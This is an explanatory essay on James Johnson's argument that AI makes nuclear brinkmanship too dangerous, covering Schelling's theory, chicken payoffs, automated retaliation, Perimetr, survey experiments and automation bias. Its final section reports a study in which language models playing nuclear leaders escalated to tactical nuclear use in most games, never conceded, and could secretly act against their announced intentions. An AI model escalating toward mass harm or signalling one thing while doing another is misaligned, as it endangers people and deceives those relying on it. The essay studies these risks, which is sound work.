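# James Johnson's argument that AI turns nuclear brinkmanship into an "algorithmic game of chicken"

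## What does Johnson argue, and why compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken?

James Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* is an essay about how artificial intelligence affects crisis bargaining between nuclear-armed states. War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, published it on 28 September 2023 with the subtitle "A Dangerous Algorithmic Game of Chicken". Johnson lectures in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. His book *AI and the Bomb* came out the same year, and a reviewer for the Arms Control Association called it the first comprehensive effort to work out how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence.

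Johnson argues that in AI-enabled warfare, the risks of nuclear brinkmanship "preclude any likely bargaining benefits". Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the shared risk of nuclear war so that the other side gives way first. Johnson wrote during the war in Ukraine, throughout which Russia had made nuclear threats. Russia had also falsely claimed that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb" (ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material), and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had accused Russia of planting explosives at a Ukrainian power plant to cause a nuclear disaster. According to Johnson, deepfakes, fake news and "false-flag" cyber operations, in which the attacker poses as somebody else, amplified these threats and accusations, though he does not say by how much.

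Johnson argues, roughly, that a nuclear-armed state can gain in a crisis by letting events slip partly out of control, because its rival fears where they may lead. This is worth doing only while the danger is tolerable and leaders can more or less judge its size. Johnson leaves that premise mostly unstated, but his conclusion depends on it. AI and the digital networks around it add danger that no leader ordered. They also make the danger harder to judge, because leaders under stress already overrate their control of events and may trust a machine's output too readily. Automating retaliation would remove the last chance to stop. A crisis can then end in a nuclear war that neither side chose, and Johnson thinks that risk outweighs anything a state might gain from brinkmanship.

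Johnson calls his argument "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence on how nuclear escalation, threats and bluffs work. Johnson (2024) points out in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that no two nuclear powers have fought a war with AI-enabled forces. The argument is therefore only as strong as its premises, the first of which is Thomas Schelling's account of how a nuclear threat can work at all.

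### A threat that nobody fully controls

A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two states both have this capability and one threatens to launch unless the other withdraws its troops, the rival knows that carrying out the threat would destroy the state that made it, over a stake worth far less than that state's survival. Johnson writes that states in this position "cannot credibly threaten intentional nuclear war". Yet nuclear states do threaten one another, and sometimes the other side backs down.

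Schelling, an American economist, worked out an explanation around 1960, drawing on his interest in chance as a tool of strategy. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1959) started with games of pure conflict, where a player acts at random so that the opponent cannot predict the next move. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that some threats are too big to use, but become usable if chance decides whether they are carried out. For example, if one passenger in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it and drown everybody unless the other rows, the other will not believe the threat. If the passenger instead starts rocking the boat, so that it *may* capsize, the other has a reason to row.

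Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". The chance can come from an accident, a third party or the imperfect way governments make decisions. Even a cool-headed government, he pointed out, may respond differently to the same event depending on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who argues most forcefully. A state therefore needs to persuade its rival only that the two of them could end up in a nuclear war, not that it would choose one.

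Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper toward the chasm, rather than the cliff edge people imagine, where one can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. The footing is so irregular that nobody can say exactly how likely a slip is. Two climbers stand on the slope, roped together. Neither can frighten the other by threatening to jump, since that would kill both, but either can do it by stepping further down, which makes it more likely that both will fall.

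Schelling thought real operations worked this way. He believed the American troop landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and because the Communist powers could raise or lower the risk through their response. This is his interpretation of one case, and no one can check what would have happened after a safer move. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described such crises as a competition in risk-taking. Much depends on how much risk each side will tolerate, so the side with more warheads does not automatically win. A state will generally take more risk when more is at stake.

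### Chicken, with numbers

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. More generally, chicken is any contest in which each side wants the other to yield and both suffer disaster if neither does. The payoffs below are only an illustration, since Johnson uses no numbers. In each cell, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

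| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each state's best move depends on the other's. A does best to stand firm if B yields, and to yield if B stands firm. The game has two equilibria in which one side always yields and the other stands firm. It also has a "mixed" equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. If p is the chance that B stands firm, A gets (1 − p) − 100p on average by standing firm and −p by yielding. These are equal when p is 1/100. So in this equilibrium each side stands firm 1 time in 100, and both do so at once 1 time in 10,000.

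A single all-or-nothing choice leaves out how risk builds gradually in brinkmanship, though. A state can hold on a little longer, see what its rival does and then give in. Suppose A stands firm for one more round and will yield at the end of it if B has not. B has an even chance of yielding during the round, so if there is no disaster, A is equally likely to end up with +1 or −1, which averages to 0. If the round also carries a risk r of disaster, whether or not B would have yielded, standing firm is worth −100r on average, while yielding at once is worth −1. Standing firm for the round is therefore better only while the risk of disaster is below 1%.

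The limit depends on how likely the rival is to yield. If B's chance of yielding is 9 in 10, A can accept a risk of up to about 1.8%; if it is 1 in 10, only about 0.2%. To play this game well, a leader would have to know the danger of the next few days to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody has ever known that about a real crisis. The risk also accumulates. Schelling's example was a threat that carries a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week the rival refuses to comply, which adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks. Getting through those weeks safely would not show that the risk was small, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

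Schelling saw that chance can also ruin the tactic. A driver who wants an armed hitchhiker to throw the gun out of the window can press the accelerator to the floor, but the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood and obeyed. *The Strategy of Conflict* contains a small model of this. The rival gets 0 by complying and 1 by defying the threat unharmed. The threatener gets 1 if the rival complies and 0 if the rival defies it and nothing happens. Disaster costs the rival X and the threatener Y. Two conditions follow:

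- the threat moves the rival only if the chance of disaster after defiance is above 1/(1 + X);
- the threat is worth making only if the chance of disaster *despite* compliance is below 1/(1 + Y).

If both costs are set at 100, each limit is about 1%. War must then be more than 1% likely if the rival refuses, and the chance of accidental war if it gives in must be less than 1%. If the accidental chance is a tenth of the chance of war after a refusal, a state can threaten any risk of war between about 1% and 10%. If it is half, the range shrinks to between 1% and 2%. If the two chances are equal, no threat is worth making.

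Johnson does not put his thesis this way, but doing so shows how much he has to establish. For brinkmanship to stop being worthwhile, AI has to make war nearly as likely when the rival gives in as when it refuses, or hide the size of the danger from the people using it. Making crises more dangerous is not enough, because if the danger after defiance and the danger after compliance rose in the same proportion, a state could make a smaller threat. Danger that would exist without any threat does not count either, since a state cannot avoid it by holding back.

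Johnson quotes with approval the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that better brakes would not make chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to produce the same fear. Johnson applies this to nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, carry orders and permit or prevent a launch. If AI improves those systems, he expects both sides to take bolder steps until the danger feels the same as before. Conversely, drivers with bad brakes slow down, provided they know that the brakes are bad. Much of Johnson's case depends on that condition, and therefore on how leaders judge risk.

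### Where the extra chance comes from

Although accidents lent force to threats, Schelling in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* still counted accidental war, false alarms and attacks set off by somebody's mischief among the "very real dangers" that a well-designed force should help to reduce. Johnson's work starts from similar dangers. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), he divides unintentional escalation into accidental, inadvertent and catalytic types.

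Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a false alarm, human error or an unauthorized act. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. Johnson cites the episode in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy.

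Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how the other side will react. For example, a state might conduct what it considers routine cyber espionage against a command network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

Catalytic escalation is war between nuclear powers that a third party sets off. No such war has happened, but the Modern War Institute article describes a minor incident that shows how one could start. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan is also a nuclear state, before Israel's defense ministry made clear that the story was false.

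These categories overlap, as Johnson acknowledges. A third party might hack a state's nuclear command system while posing as that state's rival, and the victim might then strike first, believing that an attack is coming. The third party would have caused that war, but a false picture of events would also have driven it. The two-driver version of chicken leaves out this kind of outside interference. Because of such possibilities, Johnson describes a "multiplayer game of chicken" in the essay, with the Korean Peninsula, the Taiwan Strait and the India–Pakistan border among its likely settings.

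The essay names several features of AI-enabled warfare that add chance to such crises, including speed and shorter decision time. Johnson argues that when forces react faster, each side's moves provoke the other's more quickly, leaving both with fewer options and less time to calm things down. Schelling's hitchhiker needs a few seconds to throw out the gun, but a government needs hours or days to agree on a concession, pass it down to its forces and make the other side believe it. If the fighting moves faster than that, a government that has decided to give way may still end up at war. This mechanism fits Johnson's thesis better than the others he names because it raises the danger that remains after compliance.

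Network vulnerabilities have a similar effect. Early-warning satellites, radars and data links increasingly serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and their complexity creates more opportunities for errors and intrusions. The Modern War Institute article describes a "double-sided" attack, in which an intruder hits two rivals at once and leads each to blame the other. A concession by either rival would not stop the intruder.

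Disinformation can work on leaders directly or through public anger. Johnson expects AI to make convincing fakes cheaper and more plentiful, and he mentions a deepfake video that circulated on Russian social media in 2017, in which an American B-52 bomber supposedly dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. His examples show that false stories reach nuclear-armed states, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The AWD News report, for instance, was an ordinary false article that fooled a minister without any deepfake. Hackable networks and fast weapons also predate current AI, and Johnson attributes the added chance to "the digital age" as a whole. He does not try to measure how much of it AI contributes beyond what computers and social media had already brought.

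AI also reduces human agency. As software takes over more of the detecting, interpreting and recommending, people have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong and hold back. The extreme case in Johnson's essay is a system that launches retaliation automatically once its conditions are met, with nobody able to call it off.

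## Would a machine that retaliates automatically make a nuclear threat more believable?

Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, hitting back saves nobody, so the attacker may hope that the surviving leaders will hold their fire. This weakens the threat of retaliation. A machine that retaliates automatically would take the choice away from those leaders. Johnson discusses such a machine as Schelling's "little black box", a device that nobody can stop once it is on, and gives arguments on both sides.

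The case for such a machine is that its response would depend only on what the rival did, and its owner would presumably have told the rival in advance what would trigger it. The rival would then gain nothing by prolonging a standoff to test whether the owner meant it. In the game of chicken, this is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in full view of the other driver, who is then the only one able to swerve. Putting forces on alert or letting junior officers launch also raises the risk of war, but a person must still choose to launch, and a rival may doubt that anyone would.

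The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use. Two exceptions, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated nuclear response system because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave little time to respond.

However, Johnson's account treats two different devices as one. A tripwire launches only if the rival attacks, and it is frightening because the response is certain. The other device is more like a lottery. In words that Johnson quotes, it starts a war "if the right (or wrong) combination comes up on any given day", and the draws continue until the rival complies. It is frightening because nobody knows which day the war will start. Johnson objects that automation would create terrifying uncertainty. A lottery does that by design, but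 a tripwire does it only to the extent that it can go wrong.

Johnson expects automation to make both positive and negative control of nuclear weapons more likely to fail. Positive control means the features and procedures that let nuclear forces launch when the proper authority orders it, and negative control means the features that prevent a launch at any other time. An enemy could defeat positive control with a cyberattack before launch, with drone swarms that destroy the weapons, or by corrupting the data a machine-learning system learns from (data poisoning). A third party could cause negative control to fail by staging a false-flag attack or feeding the sensors fake signals (spoofing).

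The rival has less to fear from defiance if positive control may fail, and it is in danger even when it complies if negative control may fail. A flawless tripwire would be close to an ideal threat, because war would be certain after defiance and impossible after compliance. But in the earlier example from Schelling's model, the chance of war despite compliance had to stay below about 1%. Over a 30-day crisis, that allows roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of a false launch each day. To be 95% confident that a machine was that reliable, its owner would need about 25 years of continuous crisis without a false launch. Simulated crises could replace real ones only if they were realistic, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is little real-world data on nuclear war to train such a system on.

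Hostile interference makes any such estimate even less reliable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. The games tested cyber weaknesses rather than automatic launchers, but they suggest that a rival would at least try to tamper with such a launcher.

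However, Johnson also argues that if the danger is outside both players' control, the crisis becomes less of a contest of wills, and a leader who steps back loses less reputation and status. Few people would think less of a driver who swerved to avoid a runaway truck. But this argument works best for dangers that nobody chose. When a government switches on a machine to extract a concession, the other side's public may still see giving in as surrender to blackmail.

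Johnson's moral objection comes from just-war theory, which requires a proper authority to decide to go to war. He argues that a fully automated launch would violate that requirement and lack legal fail-safes to protect the innocent. One could reply that a president who switches the machine on has exercised that authority in advance. The reply is weaker for a machine-learning system whose behavior the president cannot predict. In either case, the objection is about whether a state may build the machine, and a rival can believe a threat even if it is illegitimate.

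### What the rival would have to believe

Throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken is hard to fake. An automatic launcher can have the same effect only if the rival knows it exists and believes that it is switched on and that nobody can override it. A secret launcher might still guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack, but it cannot frighten a rival beforehand.

A state would struggle to prove that its software will retaliate automatically. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, it would be very unlikely to share the source code, because its enemy might find a weakness there. Even if it did, it could not easily show that its computers were running that version or that there was no hidden off switch. Political leaders also dislike giving up personal control over crucial decisions, so a rival has reason to doubt that they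 have done so. And if automation wins concessions, a state has an incentive to lie about having it, since a successful bluff wins the same concessions without the risk of an accidental launch.

A state could make its claim more convincing with a demonstration, or with a public announcement that would damage its leader's reputation if it proved false. The rival's spies might also confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more plausible from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat who did not trust the army.

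They add that the rival need not be certain the machine is real. With the payoffs used earlier, slightly more than a 1% chance should be enough to make the rival give in. But by the same arithmetic, ordinary nuclear threats should succeed very easily, and Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defense.

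An off switch would also present the owner with a trade-off. If it worked only after the rival had complied, it would preserve the threat but be useless if the machine malfunctioned before then. A switch that always worked would protect against malfunctions, but it would give the rival a reason to wait for the owner to use it.

### Perimetr and its human officers

Perimetr, a Soviet system known in the West as Dead Hand, is the closest thing to a real example. Johnson calls it an "automated nuclear retaliatory launch system", compares it to a doomsday machine and mentions media reports that it now uses AI. He doesn't mention that people were part of the system.

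According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Perimetr did nothing until somebody activated it. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimetr therefore automated the delegation of authority, but a human still had to launch. In that respect it was closer to American practice than to the little black box, since US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

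Perimetr's conditions were strict, too. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. A false alarm like this would not have met Perimetr's conditions, because no weapon had exploded and the leadership was still in contact. Schwartz and Horowitz, who think Perimetr may still be active in some form, describe its purpose as fundamentally defensive. Perimetr shows that a nuclear power was willing to automate part of its retaliation, but it is weak evidence about whether automation can win concessions from a rival.

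### The Estonia experiments

Because there were no historical cases to study, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered survey experiments in the UK, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

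In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, a much looser trigger than Perimetr's. British and American intelligence had confirmed in both versions that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version that the system was on.

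| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without (not significant) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without (not significant) |
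| Support for crossing the line | lower with automation | no significant difference | about 9 points lower with automation |

In the first study, 20% of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary one. For the second study, the researchers removed the sentences about who or what would make the final decision, because real systems might include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

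Each MP read both versions, in random order. Automation hardly changed their estimate of the danger, but it made them more willing to back down. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and the average on the full seven-point scale rose from 2.8 to 3.0. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought that such an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to the British public. The second explanation is close to Johnson's point about reputation, but the study tested neither.

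The 2025 version of the paper also compared both threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Among the MPs, moving from the vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control shifted willingness to back down by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and automation added a further 0.18. Making the threat explicit therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total effect. The version that *International Organization* published in January 2026 reported essentially the same results for automated versus ordinary threats.

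The experiments give some support to the argument for the little black box, more clearly among the public than among MPs. If Johnson's thesis means that automated threats win nothing, the experiments also count against it, since the MPs were somewhat more willing to give Russia what it wanted. Johnson could answer that a small gain is not worth an added risk of nuclear war.

In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by slightly more if it did not. To these respondents, holding back brought no more safety against the machine than against Putin. Such a threat should lose its force, and Johnson's argument depends on this condition. Yet respondents became less willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could itself push a target to back down. Backing down would be reasonable if the target expected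 Russia to switch the system off after getting its way, but otherwise the danger of an accident would remain.

Johnson's case depends heavily on how often a real launcher would malfunction, which a survey cannot measure. The researchers also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but convincing an adversary of this would be the hardest part of making such a threat for a real government. They studied only the target of the threat, so the results do not show whether any leader would dare to activate the machine.

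It is also hard to know how seriously to take the answers. Most of the public respondents thought Putin would carry out an explicit threat, yet between 42% and 47% still supported crossing the line. They may have put a very high value on defending a NATO ally, or regarded a single nuclear weapon as less than a total disaster. They may also have been more willing to take risks in a questionnaire than they would be in a real crisis.

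### What the nuclear powers have promised

Johnson wrote in 2023 that nuclear-armed states agreed, "for now, at least", that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighed any benefit of automating retaliation. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the UK have a broader policy that also requires human control over actions critical to "informing" such decisions. Russia had made no comparable pledge as of January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

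The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which it passed as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems that use AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, the UK, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. These included three of the four governments whose pledges the Assembly had cited. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favor. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally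 binding.

The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the session that began in 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also called for human control at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo.

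Nobody has a reliable way to check whether states are keeping these promises. Schwartz and Horowitz favor a binding ban on automated launch because a government would face greater consequences for breaking a formal public commitment, but they expect compliance to be extremely difficult or even impossible to verify. Secrecy prevents a state from proving either that it has an automatic launcher or that it has none.

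The US–China wording is also narrow. A system like Perimetr could arguably satisfy it, since the official in the bunker is human. So could a president who personally orders a launch because software mistakenly reported an incoming attack.

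## Would AI help leaders judge the risk in a crisis, or mislead them?

Johnson thinks AI would mostly mislead leaders about the risk in a crisis. He starts with the mistakes people make without AI, drawing on *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, which the political scientists Pauly and McDermott published in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 2022–23.

Pauly and McDermott think Schelling left human decisions out of his theory. An accident can make a crisis worse, but unless somebody has built a doomsday machine, a leader must still decide how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Leaders could have escalated after either incident but chose not to. Pauly and McDermott picture the brink as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips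 lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured, and can then climb back up or jump.

### Why leaders misread a crisis

Leaders in a crisis may choose badly because they underrate the risk of accidents. Johnson takes two biases that cause this from Pauly and McDermott. One is the illusion of control: people at the top of a hierarchy tend to overestimate their power over events. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, for instance, American fighters scrambled when a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and standard alert procedures had armed them with nuclear-tipped missiles. Routines like this made the crisis more dangerous than the leaders intended.

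Leaders also tend to see an adversary as more centralized and disciplined than it is. They know that their own government is divided, and they assume the adversary knows it too. A leader with this bias would have assumed that Moscow decided to shoot down the U-2 over Cuba. Johnson adds that people who expect hostility read ambiguous information as proof of it, and that groups often blame a whole outside group for an attack by one of its members.

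Anger then gives leaders a reason to strike back. Johnson cites a 2017 article by McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi, who argue that the psychology of revenge explains why policymakers readily commit to retaliation that looks irrational. The desire for revenge can deter a rival without any machine, since the rival cannot count on the survivors of a nuclear attack to hold their fire. But that desire is just as strong when people have blamed the wrong attacker. According to Johnson, fear often has the opposite effect because frightened people generally avoid risks, while enraged people tend to misjudge them.

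Stress makes these problems worse, because leaders in a crisis get a lot of ambiguous information and have little time or sleep. Johnson expects them to cope by simplifying, so a mistaken view of the adversary becomes harder to change when it most needs correcting.

Leaders also get little practice at judging nuclear risk. McDermott (2026) points out in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that weather forecasters are good at predicting rain because they forecast often and soon find out whether they were right. Nuclear brinkmanship offers hardly any such feedback. McDermott worries most about "personalist" leaders, who face few institutional checks and surround themselves with loyalists. Few people near such a leader would understand the limits of a new technology, and some of those who did would be afraid to mention them.

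However, Pauly and McDermott use this psychology to explain why brinkmanship works. Threats are effective because each side fears that the other's leader will act irrationally. Johnson uses much the same psychology to argue that brinkmanship is no longer worthwhile. Since leaders were angry, tired and overconfident long before AI, he has to show that AI makes their judgment worse.

### Could AI correct these mistakes?

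Johnson concedes that AI could help. It can sort through large amounts of data in real time, improve commanders' view of the battlefield and, at first sight, give them more time to think. By taking over some of the mental work, it could also reduce stress and make people less prone to bias and groupthink. He also recommends using machine-learning simulations to challenge conventional wisdom, though as preparation for a crisis rather than as advice during one.

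*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, goes further. It starts from the idea that restraint is harder when each side knows little about the other's strength and resolve, so algorithms should support deterrence if they reduce that uncertainty. CSIS also reasons that because wars are rare, a system trained on past events would probably treat extra surveillance flights as routine. That would offset the tendency McDermott describes for overconfident people to ignore how rare an event normally is. But a system trained on few wars may also fail to recognize the start of one.

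In 2023 CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played leaders of a state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS told one group how capable the rival's AI was and left the other group uncertain. In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The uncertain group made more effort to contact the rival through diplomats.

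CSIS concludes that the finding runs against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is thin, since a game with 29 players could easily miss a real difference. Nobody in the games received advice from an AI, so the games cannot show whether such advice would improve or distort a leader's judgment.

Johnson doubts the benefits mainly because AI also speeds up the fighting. Leaders then have less time to consult people who disagree with them, and they may miss subtle diplomatic signals. A government in a crisis often needs to show that it will not give way but is holding its fire for now, and a hurried adversary may notice only the refusal to give way.

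AI has made some military work faster. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. The system gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

Whether speed cancels the benefit depends on how much time each side saves. Suppose a government has 60 minutes before its rival's next move and needs 40 to work out what is happening, leaving 20 for discussion. If AI cuts the analysis to 10 minutes, the government has 50 minutes to talk. But if the rival's AI also lets it move after 25 minutes, only 15 are left, five fewer than without AI. In this example, the government ends up with less time to talk only if the rival moves in under 30 minutes. Johnson assumes that the loss will usually be bigger than the gain, but he offers no measurements. AI does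 not shorten a missile's flight, so a government warned of an attack would keep whatever time the analysis saved.

### What a wrong estimate costs

In the earlier example of chicken, standing firm for another round made sense only if the risk of disaster was below 1%. Suppose leaders believe the risk is 0.5%. They expect to lose 0.5 points on average by standing firm and 1 point by yielding, so they stand firm. If the true risk is 3%, they lose 3 points on average, three times what they would have lost by yielding.

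Overestimating the risk does less harm. Leaders who believe the risk is 3% when it is 0.5% will yield and lose 1 point instead of 0.5. In this example, too much caution can never lose them more than 1 point a round, while the loss from too much confidence grows with the true risk. The biases Johnson describes are therefore especially harmful, because they mostly make leaders underestimate the danger.

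Being unsure does much less harm, provided leaders admit it. Suppose they think the risk is probably 0.5% but see a one-in-five chance that it is 3%. Their average estimate is then 1%, the point at which yielding is as good as standing firm. If they think 3% is any more likely than that, they should yield. So leaders can avoid standing firm when they should yield, even without an accurate estimate, as long as they know how wrong their estimate might be.

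Jervis's remark about brakes applies here too, since leaders who know that AI has added danger can compensate by acting more cautiously. Suppose AI raises the risk that a naval patrol near a rival's coast leads to war from 0.5% to 1.5%. A government that knows this can keep its ships far enough away to bring the risk back to 0.5%. On Schelling's theory, the patrol should then put about as much pressure on the rival as before, because the shared risk of war is the same.

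AI would spoil brinkmanship, then, only if leaders failed to see the added risk or could not reduce it once a confrontation had begun. Johnson has a plausible case that they would fail to see it. Armed forces buy a system for its advertised strengths and may discover its flaws only when it fails. McDermott gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that contractors and some military officials trusted too much before crashes killed more than sixty people. But governments have noticed at least the most obvious danger of AI, since several have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

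### Do people trust machines too much?

Johnson expects people to treat an algorithm's judgment as authoritative. They may believe the judgment rests on hard science or that the algorithm works at a speed and complexity beyond human ability, or they may fear the machine will outsmart them. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

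Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths in real military operations. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries failed in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, however, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected the system's correct identification under extreme stress.

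Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but switching was not always a mistake because the advice was sometimes right.

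In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

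Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The number of trials Kahn and colleagues analyzed matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

These results count against the idea that military users will simply obey a machine. Training may help, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were identifying aircraft, which is very different from a head of state judging whether a nuclear rival is bluffing. The experiment also could not test whether users would wrongly fail to act because a machine gave no warning.

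The cadets did well partly because they had been told how reliable the advice was. They switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Nobody could tell a president as reliably how well software predicts nuclear escalation, because there are so few real cases to test it on. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An early-warning system that had been right for years might therefore be especially hard to doubt when it was wrong.

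### How language models behave in simulated crises

Defense and national security organizations have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which Johnson's essay does not discuss. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three of these models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, would act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

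In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. GPT-5.2 used them in every game with a deadline, but in 17% of its open-ended games, which works out to one of the six sides it played. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

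Payne also included random accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one. Only the affected player knew it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, with strikes that its written reasoning described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Accidents turned both choices into all-out nuclear war. Payne set the accident rate, so the games cannot show how likely accidents are in reality. They do show that one accident can be enough to cause all-out war when a player's choice is already close to it.

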